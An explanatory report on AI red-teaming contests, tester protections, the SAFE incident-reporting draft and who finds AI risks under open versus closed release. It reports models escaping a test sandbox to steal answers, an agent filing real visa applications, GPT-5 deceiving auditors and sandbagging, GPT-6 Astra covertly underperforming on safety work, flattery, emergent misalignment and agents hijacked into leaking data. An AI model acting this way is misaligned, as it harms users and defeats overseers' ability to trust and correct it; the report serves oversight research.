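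This is a problem for the argument that more testers make a model safer. In the formula for many independent testers, a flaw counts as found when one person finds it. At DEF CON, the finder also had to collect evidence and persuade a judge, and each additional tester made the queue longer. McGregor and colleagues recommend several ways to shorten the queue, including a report template, a public list of accepted reports to prevent duplicates, and reputation scores that let judges filter out people with a poor record.

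### What the chat page allowed

Most of the accepted reports came through the chat page. The organisers had intended it as a warm-up before participants submitted automated tests through a programming interface, but the page was much easier to use. OLMo's weights were public, but the event's tools did not support attacks computed from them. The results are therefore better evidence for letting the public question a model than for letting people download one. Two days with few tools was a poor test of methods that use the weights, so the results don't show that weights are useless to testers.

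Hosting the model also helped the judges because the system recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the attempts in which OLMo had behaved well. Someone testing a private copy would have to keep their own record, and the developer would have to trust it.

But participants also couldn't see the cause of some failures from the chat page. While processing reports, the judges discovered that WildGuard was more lenient than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse instead of sending a refusal itself, so OLMo could still answer. Many reports reflected this setup. Someone who could read the event's code might have found the cause directly.

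The two-day event led to changes in the model card before it ended. Participants also found several ways around WildGuard that its developers had not known about, and Ai2 expected to use the reports to improve the next versions of both models.

### Three other contests

The 2024 event was a sequel to one at DEF CON in August 2023, where eight companies, most of them with closed models, let visitors try to make their chatbots misbehave. OpenAI held an online contest in 2025 for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models. The security company Gray Swan and the British AI Security Institute ran a much bigger contest on AI agents that year.

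| Contest | What participants could use | Scale | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | Eight companies' models on the organisers' laptops, for 50 minutes at a time | 2,244 people and more than 17,000 conversations, about 15% of them successful | A public report in 2024 |
| DEF CON 2024 | OLMo and its filter, mostly through a chat page | 495 people, 200 reports | A revised model card, and reports for use in later versions |
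| gpt-oss-20b, 2025 | The full weights | $500,000 in prizes, up to five issues per team | A promised public set of tests based on confirmed findings |
| AI agents, 2025 | 22 hosted agents in 44 simulated workplaces | 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 of them successful | A standard test built from the strongest attacks |

In 2023, visitors chose from 21 set tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or make a false political claim. The organisers' report, *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* (Storchan, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), found that successful attempts often looked much like ordinary use. The contest measured how often people could cause failures that the organisers already had in mind. A year later, participants had to choose their own target and show that the failure was systematic, which produced fewer but more useful findings.

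The agent contest also gave participants set goals, such as making an agent send private data to the wrong person or carry out a forbidden payment. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about one attempt in 30 succeeded. But if each attempt independently had that chance, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Nearly all the agents broke their rules within 10 to 100 attempts on most tasks. Attacks that worked on one agent often worked on others, and larger or more capable models were not reliably safer.

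The organisers could judge 1.8 million attempts, too many for any human panel to read, because they had defined success in advance and software could check whether an agent had broken a particular rule. A contest designed this way mostly finds the kinds of failure its designers thought of. An open-ended contest can find failures nobody anticipated, but somebody has to read each report.

OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss-20b was open-ended. OpenAI asked teams for previously unreported flaws, including deception and attempts to cheat on tests, and limited each team to five issues, which kept the reading manageable. Judges scored the submissions for severity, breadth, novelty and how easily others could reproduce them. Only this contest, of the four, was built around downloadable weights, so participants could run as many tests as their own machines allowed.

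The contest opened on 5 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model, and lasted about three weeks, so any flaws participants found were already in other people's copies. A public set of tests can help developers avoid the same flaws in later models. A public contest on a hosted copy could have run before the release, alongside OpenAI's own safety tests.

### Protection for testers

Participants in all these contests had permission to attack the models, but people who test a closed service on their own initiative usually don't have it. Companies' terms of service often forbid the behaviour that safety testing requires, and a company that detects it may close the tester's account or threaten legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, reports that these risks discourage some researchers from testing models or publishing what they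 find.

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. Under a technical one, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. A company cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal posing as one, so Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

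A company's promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies, and a criminal could try to use it as cover. Security researchers have similar protections, but McGregor and colleagues note that the culture of cooperation behind them took decades to develop. McGregor and colleagues want governments to protect independent testing even where a company has no reporting programme. People who test a downloaded model on their own machine need this protection less, because they have no account to lose. Organised contests could not reveal this advantage of open weights, because everyone who took part already had permission.

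### One report for every affected developer

A tester who finds a flaw also has to work out whom to tell. Several models may share the flaw, and their developers may want the evidence in different forms or have no address for reports. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues propose a common reporting system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025).

1. The finder fills in a standard report. It identifies the system and its version, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and states which policy the behaviour violates and who might suffer.
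2. The finder follows agreed rules of conduct, for example by not collecting more private data than the test requires.
3. The developer accepts reports about a broad range of flaws, including those that are not security vulnerabilities, and protects people who follow the rules.
4. A shared coordination centre passes the report to every developer whose system may have the flaw, and to others who need to act on it.

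Suppose a student finds a way to disguise harmful requests that works on five companies' models. Today, the student may tell one company and leave the other four exposed. Under the proposal, one report would reach all five, and each could test its own model before the student publishes.

The last step works less well for open weights because the coordination centre has no list of the people who have copies, so it can reach them only through a public announcement. McGregor and colleagues do not settle what developers should disclose or when.

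The proposal would also increase the number of reports, because legal protection encourages more people to test and the coordination centre would send each report to several companies. A standard form makes reports easier to check, but if the centre only forwarded them, five companies might each have to check the same report, work that Ai2's judges did once. A centre with its own reviewers could check each report before passing it on, but it would need funding to pay them.

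### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a newer group separate from the AI Alliance, has focused on incidents, in which an AI system has already done something it should not have. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026 to build and share open tools for protecting AI systems and the software they use. Six days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their closed-off environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to take the test's answers.

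SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes this disclosure as the event that preceded the Alliance. The Stack, a technology news site, links the launch to the release of Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A coalition of this size is hard to assemble in six days, so the break-in probably made an existing plan more urgent.

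The Alliance had more than 120 member organisations by 4 August, including Microsoft, Cisco, Cloudflare, Intel, Hugging Face, Visa and the French AI developer Mistral. Some contributed tools, such as Microsoft's PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. According to The Stack, Anthropic's Dario Amodei explained that he was worried about people turning open-weight models into weapons.

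All three companies do work with the Linux Foundation on security. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) named them among the founders of Akrites, a joint effort to fix and disclose vulnerabilities in important open-source software. However, Akrites mainly deals with faults in other people's code, and a company has more to lose when it reports its own agents' accidents.

Nvidia's control of the Alliance was another concern. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, calls it "a little troubling" for one company to direct such a group. On 2 September, about five weeks after the launch, the Alliance became a Linux Foundation project. This should make it easier for Nvidia's competitors to contribute, but it did not change the membership of the group that wrote the first proposals.

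### How SAFE would handle an incident

On 4 August, the Alliance published a draft for a reporting system called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The draft covers both open and closed AI systems. Developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could take part. Governments could observe but would have no control.

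In a hypothetical case, a travel company uses an AI agent to compare hotel prices. The agent finds a password in an old document and uses it to open a hotel chain's customer records.

**Deciding whether to report.** Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the events that members would have to report. They include an AI system entering or exploiting someone else's system without permission, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a real target after its operator suspects it has no permission. The travel company's case clearly qualifies. Its engineers would have to report it even if they had believed the hotel database was only a test copy, because under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Members would also have to report certain near misses, which might include an agent trying a password that no longer worked.

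The travel company keeps the agent's instructions, a record of its steps, the tools it used, and the permissions and passwords it had as evidence. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, serves as the flight recorder.

**Telling others.** Cybersecurity Dive and Axios describe the deadlines, which put the people at immediate risk first.

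| Deadline | What the travel company does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the hotel chain |
| 72 hours | Tells customers if their data was credibly exposed |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first report in confidence |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, if security, the law and the investigation allow it |
| 90 days | Reports on its repairs |

Reviewers at SAFE examine the whole system, including the model, its safeguards and tools, the monitoring, the staff and the suppliers. They then compare the case with others to find patterns. If four members had reported agents using passwords they found in documents, for example, SAFE could recommend that companies block this and could publish a test of whether the block works. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) also mentions model configurations and attack-detection rules that anyone could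 reuse.

The harness is especially important for open-weight models because it gives the company running the agent a record of use that the model's developer lacks. If that company belongs to SAFE, its reports could give the developer information that would otherwise stay private. Operators who have not joined, or who use the model to commit crimes, would not send reports.

### Why an open group chose confidential reports

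The Alliance argues on its website that open systems are safer because people can inspect them, yet it wants companies to report incidents in private. The Linux Foundation says companies now usually investigate incidents internally and keep the lessons to themselves, so without confidentiality they may not report at all. A full record of an incident can also contain working passwords, customers' data and instructions for repeating the attack.

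Near misses make the best case for confidentiality. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell, who works on AI security at Suzu Labs, as saying that when an agent probes a boundary and fails, the incident "never gets published". No customer complains and no law requires a notice, so the company can say nothing. Krell adds that the usual system for vulnerabilities doesn't fit these cases, since there is often no patch to issue.

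The drafters took their model from aviation. Pilots in the United States can report mistakes in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who once used it after mistakenly flying into restricted airspace, compares the two systems in *Safe for Whom?* on CircleID. The technology company TinyFish makes a similar comparison in its newsletter.

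| | NASA's system for pilots | The SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA, which neither regulates pilots nor employs them | The Alliance's own exchange |
| Identity of the reporter | NASA removes it and returns the identifying slip | Removal is a stated principle, without a working system yet |
| Protection from punishment | The regulator waives fines for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days | None |
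| Who can learn from the results | Anyone, through a public database and bulletins | The public, where SAFE considers publication safe |

The lack of protection could discourage companies from taking part. TinyFish notes that the draft leaves regulators' and victims' legal rights intact, so the records a company saves for SAFE could become evidence against it in court. The hotel chain's lawyers could ask for the same files that SAFE's reviewers need. A member with cautious lawyers might save fewer records or define fewer events as incidents. A week after publication, before anyone had to report a serious failure, Nvidia security executive Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share.

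Testers and companies may thus both get into legal trouble for revealing a flaw. The case for protecting companies is weaker, however, because the company may have caused the harm. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots have. He adds that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray even if the pilot reports nothing, whereas outsiders often learn of an AI incident only if the company discloses it. According to Flores, Anthropic began searching its own logs for similar cases after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic published its findings on 31 July. If he is right about the sequence, OpenAI's public report helped Anthropic find its own problem, which a confidential report to a group that neither company had joined would not have done.

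Accascina accepts confidential reports but wants the lessons to be public by default. He says exceptions should be narrow, documented and temporary, and that the company whose system failed should not decide them alone. He warns that otherwise the many developers outside the Alliance will repeat mistakes its members already understand. He also wants international public bodies involved from the start in defining what counts as an incident, since the first members' definitions may be hard to change.

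His suggestion preserves much of what openness is supposed to achieve. To protect their own systems, outsiders need to know that agents use passwords they find in documents, and they need the test for this behavior. They rarely need the hotel guests' names or the travel company's passwords. But without the evidence, the lesson is hard to check, so outsiders would have to trust SAFE's reviewers, much as people who rely on system cards have to trust the companies that write them.

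### SAFE and government reporting rules

SAFE was still a draft open for comments when the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*. Since then, the US government has started to develop its own system. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the case that came just before this, in which Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. Nobody processed the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

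The White House's new AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the task force was still considering how companies should share this information at the end of November. A government process could cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether or not they join the Alliance, but companies may report less freely to an authority that can punish them. Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that overly broad mandatory rules can discourage companies from volunteering early warnings, and favors keeping mandatory and voluntary reporting separate.

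Existing laws only partly covered the Hugging Face break-in. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, says California officials decided the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. SAFE's draft sets a lower threshold than California's law and includes a review by people outside the company, but neither provision would apply to OpenAI's models unless OpenAI joined.

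## Who found known AI risks first, and with what access

Nobody has run a controlled trial of open against closed release, so the best evidence comes from comparing documented discoveries. The relevant facts in each case are when the model or dataset came out, when somebody reported the problem, what access the finder needed and how the developer responded. Most discovery dates are publication dates, because finders rarely say when they first noticed the problem.

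### Three discoveries that relied on openness

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B in March 2022, a dataset of nearly six billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that 3,226 entries probably led to images of child sexual abuse. Outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them.

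Thiel could not legally collect and view abuse images, so he used LAION's published estimates of how explicit each image was to pick out likely entries. He then used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, to compare the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. Many links had stopped working by then, so the dataset had probably linked to more abuse images than he found. LAION took the dataset offline when the report appeared, and in August 2024 it published a new version without 2,236 suspect links.

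This search was possible only because LAION had published the list. Nobody could have reconstructed it from Stable Diffusion's weights, and if a company had trained a model on the same images in private, Thiel would have had nothing to search. But the discovery took almost 21 months, and by then Stable Diffusion's weights had been public for more than a year. PhotoDNA was over ten years old when LAION compiled the list, so in principle someone could have run the check before publication. There had also been a warning in 2021, when Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined an earlier, smaller LAION dataset and found pornography and images of rape.

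The second case concerns DeepSeek's R1, whose weights the company published in January 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al.) says that this release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure programs when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects in China. About 19% of its programs had serious vulnerabilities when the request mentioned none, compared with about 27% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

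A programmer could not have noticed this from one program. A tester needs about 430 programs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 19% and 27%. Anyone could have generated them through DeepSeek's own service, but a hidden filter or instruction there might have caused the results. CrowdStrike ruled that out by running its own copy of R1. CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow Chinese political rules had side effects, but DeepSeek has not published the training data that could confirm this.

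Apollo Research, a safety laboratory in London, made the third discovery. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) reports that Z.ai's model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect later models. The report came 51 days after Z.ai published the weights. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Training rewards good behaviour, and it becomes less reliable if a model chooses its behaviour to control how training changes it.

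Apollo could study this because GLM-5.3's full reasoning is available to outsiders. Companies with closed models usually show customers at most a summary of the reasoning, but their own staff can read all of it. OpenAI describes related behaviour in its models, which it calls "metagaming", where a model reasons about how a test or training exercise works and what it rewards. By the end of one stage of training, this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in a safety test. OpenAI's staff could follow the change during training, whereas people who download a finished model usually see only the result.

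### Two discoveries in closed models

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Within days, users were posting examples of extreme flattery, including praise for absurd business plans and for decisions to stop taking medication. Casper and colleagues add that outside evaluators found the model encouraged self-harm. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

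Users produced the evidence that made OpenAI act, but some of the company's expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, according to its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had no test for flattery, and it went ahead because the formal tests looked good and people in a small trial seemed to like the update. It had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse.

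This flaw appeared in ordinary conversation, and hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, so publishing the weights could hardly have sped up the discovery by more than a day or two. Publishing them would also have prevented the rollback.

OpenAI's staff were the first to notice a subtler problem in GPT-6 Astra, which abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when they gave it safety research. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports a test with matched programming tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as research on making AI more capable, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. The model did not say it was holding back, and OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly missed it. The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model had about the tasks.

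An outsider with an ordinary account could have made the same comparison, but would have needed a reason to suspect the difference. OpenAI's researchers had a reason because they were using the model for safety research. They could also test versions from different points in training, and those tests showed that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, though not exactly why. Outsiders who had not found the problem themselves could learn of it only once OpenAI published the report.

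### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, reports a discovery outsiders made by altering a closed model. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. They then asked the altered model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were clearly harmful or hostile, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

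The team also trained a copy on nearly identical code, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This copy did not become hostile, so the insecure code alone could not explain the hostility. The apparent deception of the user seems to have mattered too. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites the result as evidence that training a model for one harmful purpose can make it behave harmfully in unrelated situations.

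Betley and colleagues found a weaker version of the same effect in an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which showed that the problem was not limited to GPT-4o or OpenAI's service. Open weights also let other researchers look for the mechanism, which they could not do through a service that returned only the altered model's answers. In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion weights. In related work, they suppressed most of the bad behaviour by removing a pattern they had found in a model's internal calculations.

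OpenAI's researchers published a similar explanation for GPT-4o in the same month, using access that nobody outside the company had. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the damage. Open weights let outsiders explain the effect independently and test their explanation on several models, though not before OpenAI had its own.

### Outsiders whom the developer invites

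Developers can also give selected outsiders more access than the public has. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes tests of GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. In test scenarios, the model sometimes gave auditors false measurements to avoid regulatory violations, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, or did badly on purpose so that nobody would remove its abilities. GPT-5 did these things less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

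Apollo found this behaviour before any customer could use the model, so OpenAI was still free to delay or change the release.

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR had privileged access to examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

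The weakness was in how a company monitored its models, so downloading a model's weights could not have revealed it. Evaluators need access to the company's records to find such a problem, and that access could be a condition of releasing any model, open or closed.

### The discoveries side by side

The table lists these cases by the release date of the model, dataset or service involved.

| Problem | Release | Public report | Who found it | Access used | Response |
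|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse images in LAION-5B | March 2022 | December 2023 | Stanford Internet Observatory | Published list of training images | LAION withdrew the list and later published a cleaned version |
| Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o | August 2024, for the fine-tuning service | February 2025 | Betley and colleagues | Fine-tuning service, then open weights | OpenAI and outside teams studied the cause; OpenAI found that retraining reversed it |
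| Less secure code from DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | November 2025 | CrowdStrike | Own copy of the weights | Public warning; existing copies unchanged |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | April 2025 | April 2025 | Users, after a hint from testers | Ordinary use | OpenAI restored the previous version within days |
| Deception by GPT-5 in tests | August 2025 | August 2025 | Apollo Research | Invitation to test before release | OpenAI could use the results before release |
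| Weak monitoring at Anthropic | Risk report covering July 2026 | October 2026 | METR | Unpublished examples | METR published a critical review |
| GLM-5.3's reasoning about its training | August 2026 | October 2026 | Apollo Research | The model's full reasoning | Public warning; existing copies unchanged |
| Covert underperformance by GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | November 2026 | OpenAI's staff | Daily use, and versions saved during training | OpenAI published its tests; cause still unknown |

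How soon a problem was reported after release depended more on how visible it was than on whether the model was open. Flattery in a closed model was reported within days. Abuse images in an open dataset went unreported for 21 months because almost nobody was looking for them with the right tool.

The three discoveries that relied on openness also used different kinds of it: a list of training data, a private copy of a model and the text of a model's reasoning. A developer could publish any one of these without the others. Only CrowdStrike clearly benefited from running the weights itself. Anyone using the service could have seen the problem it found, but CrowdStrike needed the weights to identify the source. These cases show what each kind of access makes possible, but they are too few and uneven to show how often each one leads to a discovery.

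### How researchers use open weights

Studies of published research are a broader but less direct measure. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) looked at frequently cited papers that mention any of eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. They found 258 papers whose use of a model required its weights, and sorted these uses into seven groups, with many papers in more than one.

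| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through a closed service? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining the model's internal workings | 27% | To a very limited extent |
| Compressing the model | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Further general training on large datasets | 8% | No |
| Combining models or parts of models | 8% | No |
| Testing how the model runs on different hardware | 1% | No |

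By comparison, researchers who used closed models did almost nothing except prompt them and study the answers. Miller and colleagues first collected papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3, none of which involved fine-tuning those models. They then searched further and found eight papers that involved fine-tuning the older GPT-3 family.

These figures are weaker evidence about safety than they seem. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only sent prompts to an open model, so the 258 papers can't be used to estimate what share of all research needs weights. They also counted all kinds of uses of weights, and in many of the fine-tuning papers, researchers simply taught a model more chemistry or Chinese. But some of the work did expose risks. In one study, researchers used a model's weights to design images that let them control its answers more than 80% of the time. Another found that small changes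 to a single layer could lead a model to give harmful answers about biotechnology and finance.

Compression matters for safety because many people run compressed copies, which need less memory, and the developer may have tested only the full version. Outsiders need the weights to check whether a compressed copy still refuses dangerous requests. The same applies to merged models, which combine the weights of several others. Nobody outside the company can compress or merge a closed model, so some of the risks that outsiders can study with open weights arise mainly because the weights are open.

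Other questions apply to every model but need access that closed services don't give. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports that its authors know of no closed model since GPT-3 and its early rival Jurassic-1 that reveals the probability of an answer chosen by the researcher. With the weights, a researcher can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's successive word fragments:

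P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a dangerous answer has 20 fragments and the model gives each one a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million. A tester who could only ask questions would need about a million attempts to see it once. A tester with the weights can calculate that probability in seconds and check whether further training raises it. The calculation is for one exact wording, so the chance of getting a similar answer in any wording is higher.

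To trace a behaviour's origin, researchers often also need the training data and checkpoints, which few developers publish. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* adds that training the same model several times from different random starting points gives stronger evidence. Repeated training shows which behaviours appear every time, but few researchers could afford it.

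Cost also limits which open models people study. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internal workings of models. About 61% of those written after February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open models were already available, but loading a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of fast memory, and GLM-5.3 would need about 1.5 terabytes at the same precision. So a behaviour that occurs only in the largest models can go unstudied for some time after anyone can download them.

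### How far open models trail

If a risk comes with a new ability, it will probably appear first in a closed model, because the most capable models are usually closed. Outsiders can study it in an open-weight model only after one gains the same ability, so their wait depends on the lag between closed and open models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on a general index of ability. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score to the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, 93 days after a closed model had reached its score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight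 model, was 175 days behind at release. The research group Epoch AI uses its own similar index.

Other researchers measure dangerous abilities directly. The British AI Security Institute tested models on short hacking tasks and simulated attacks against whole computer networks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It compared GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models and found a shorter lag than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison for GLM-5.3. *SoK* (2026) reviews how well AI systems find, confirm and repair software flaws.

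| Estimate | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *SoK*, November 2026 | Software vulnerability research | About 8 months on benchmarks |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months for the best Chinese model, 6 for the best American one |

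The lag may be longer for hacking than for general ability. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks. That suggests a lag of about five months, compared with Raschka's figure of two months at release. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July, while models that anyone can download had become better at hacking.

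The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public tests may understate the lag.

All of these figures probably understate the head start of a leading company's staff. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *SoK* reports that publicly available systems took up to 7 to 9 months to match the first AI system anywhere that could find and confirm software flaws at a high level, and open-weight models took up to 10 to 14 months. People working with open weights may therefore encounter a new danger about a year after company staff first could.

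An invented example shows how such a delay affects the order of discovery. Suppose a flaw appears in a company's private model, and the company's staff would find it an average of 0.5 times a year. Seven months later, the company launches the model as a service, and its users would find the flaw once a year. After twelve months, an open-weight model with the same flaw comes out, and the people who download it would find the flaw three times a year.

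| Who finds the flaw first | If all three groups start together | With the delays |
|---|---|---|
| The company's staff | 11% | 41% |
| Users of the service | 22% | 32% |
| People with open weights | 67% | 27% |

Although people with open weights search six times as fast as the staff, they find the flaw first in only about a quarter of cases. They could still be the first to publish if the staff kept quiet. The example also assumes that the open-weight model has the same flaw, which may be untrue if the flaw comes from one company's training methods.

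GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern. In GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, OpenAI found essentially no gap between performance on safety research and on other work. If covert underperformance arises only in models above a certain level of ability, researchers with weaker open-weight models could have searched carefully and found nothing.

The lag of a few months between closed and open models matters much less for problems that don't depend on new abilities, because outsiders can still find them first. Emergent misalignment appears even in very small open models, so researchers could have found it there before anyone trained GPT-4o. The images in LAION-5B were a data collection problem, and R1's response to political subjects probably came from DeepSeek's own training.

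A lag can also give people time to prepare, as NTIA assumed when it advised watching closed models. AISI describes the lag as a short window for defenders, and a company that finds a dangerous ability and keeps it secret shortens that window.

### Discoveries that nobody can count

The known cases are the ones that somebody chose to publish. They leave out flaws that a company found and quietly fixed before release, as well as flaws that it found and hid. Published cases therefore make companies look worse at finding flaws than they are, and perhaps better at disclosing them.

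METR's review gives a rare view of this missing evidence. The examples that Anthropic had withheld changed METR's opinion of the company's monitoring. But companies do sometimes disclose what outsiders would have struggled to find. OpenAI, for example, published the results on GPT-6 Astra even though they were embarrassing.

Open models have a bias in the other direction. Nearly 90% of the papers in Miller and colleagues' open-model sample had an author at an academic institution, which they think is probably because academics publish more than other users do. A company that finds a flaw in a model it downloaded and switches to another may tell nobody.

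Criminals' discoveries are the hardest to count. Rishi Bommasani, one of Kapoor's co-authors, gave part of the reason in a 2024 Tech Brew interview, *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?* He said investigators might know that someone is interfering in an election but often cannot tell who is responsible or whether they are using a language model. With an open-weight model, there may be no company logs to check, so a criminal could be the first to find a flaw without anyone ever recording it.

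Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method could estimate how many flaws a model has:

estimated total = (flaws found by staff × flaws found by outsiders) / flaws found by both

Suppose staff find 40 flaws, outsiders find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100 flaws. The two groups have found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain to be found. The method assumes the groups search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both groups mostly find the same easy flaws, the true total is higher than the estimate.

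This comparison would also show how many flaws outsiders found that staff had missed, which is 18 in the example. Public contests already provide lists of what outsiders find. Companies would have to give their own lists, including flaws they fixed before release, to an evaluator who could compare the two confidentially.

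## Whether findings become fixes once weights are public

A corrected version of an open-weight model protects only the people who replace their old copy. Some keep the old one because they miss the announcement, prefer the flawed version, or have already built a product or another model on it and don't want to start again.

### How long old versions stay in use

Little direct data exists on how long people keep an old version of a model, but figures on downloads and requests give some idea. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that downloads of several DeepSeek models rose sharply at launch and grew more slowly after several weeks. Most people who download a model when it is new will not get a later correction unless they download the model again.

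Suppose the rate of new downloads halves every three weeks after a model's release. About 81% of all downloads would have happened by day 51, when Apollo Research reported on GLM-5.3's reasoning about its training. CrowdStrike reported on R1's insecure code ten months after that model's release, when there would be almost no new downloads. Real figures are harder to interpret, since some people delete a model after trying it and some programs download the same file repeatedly.

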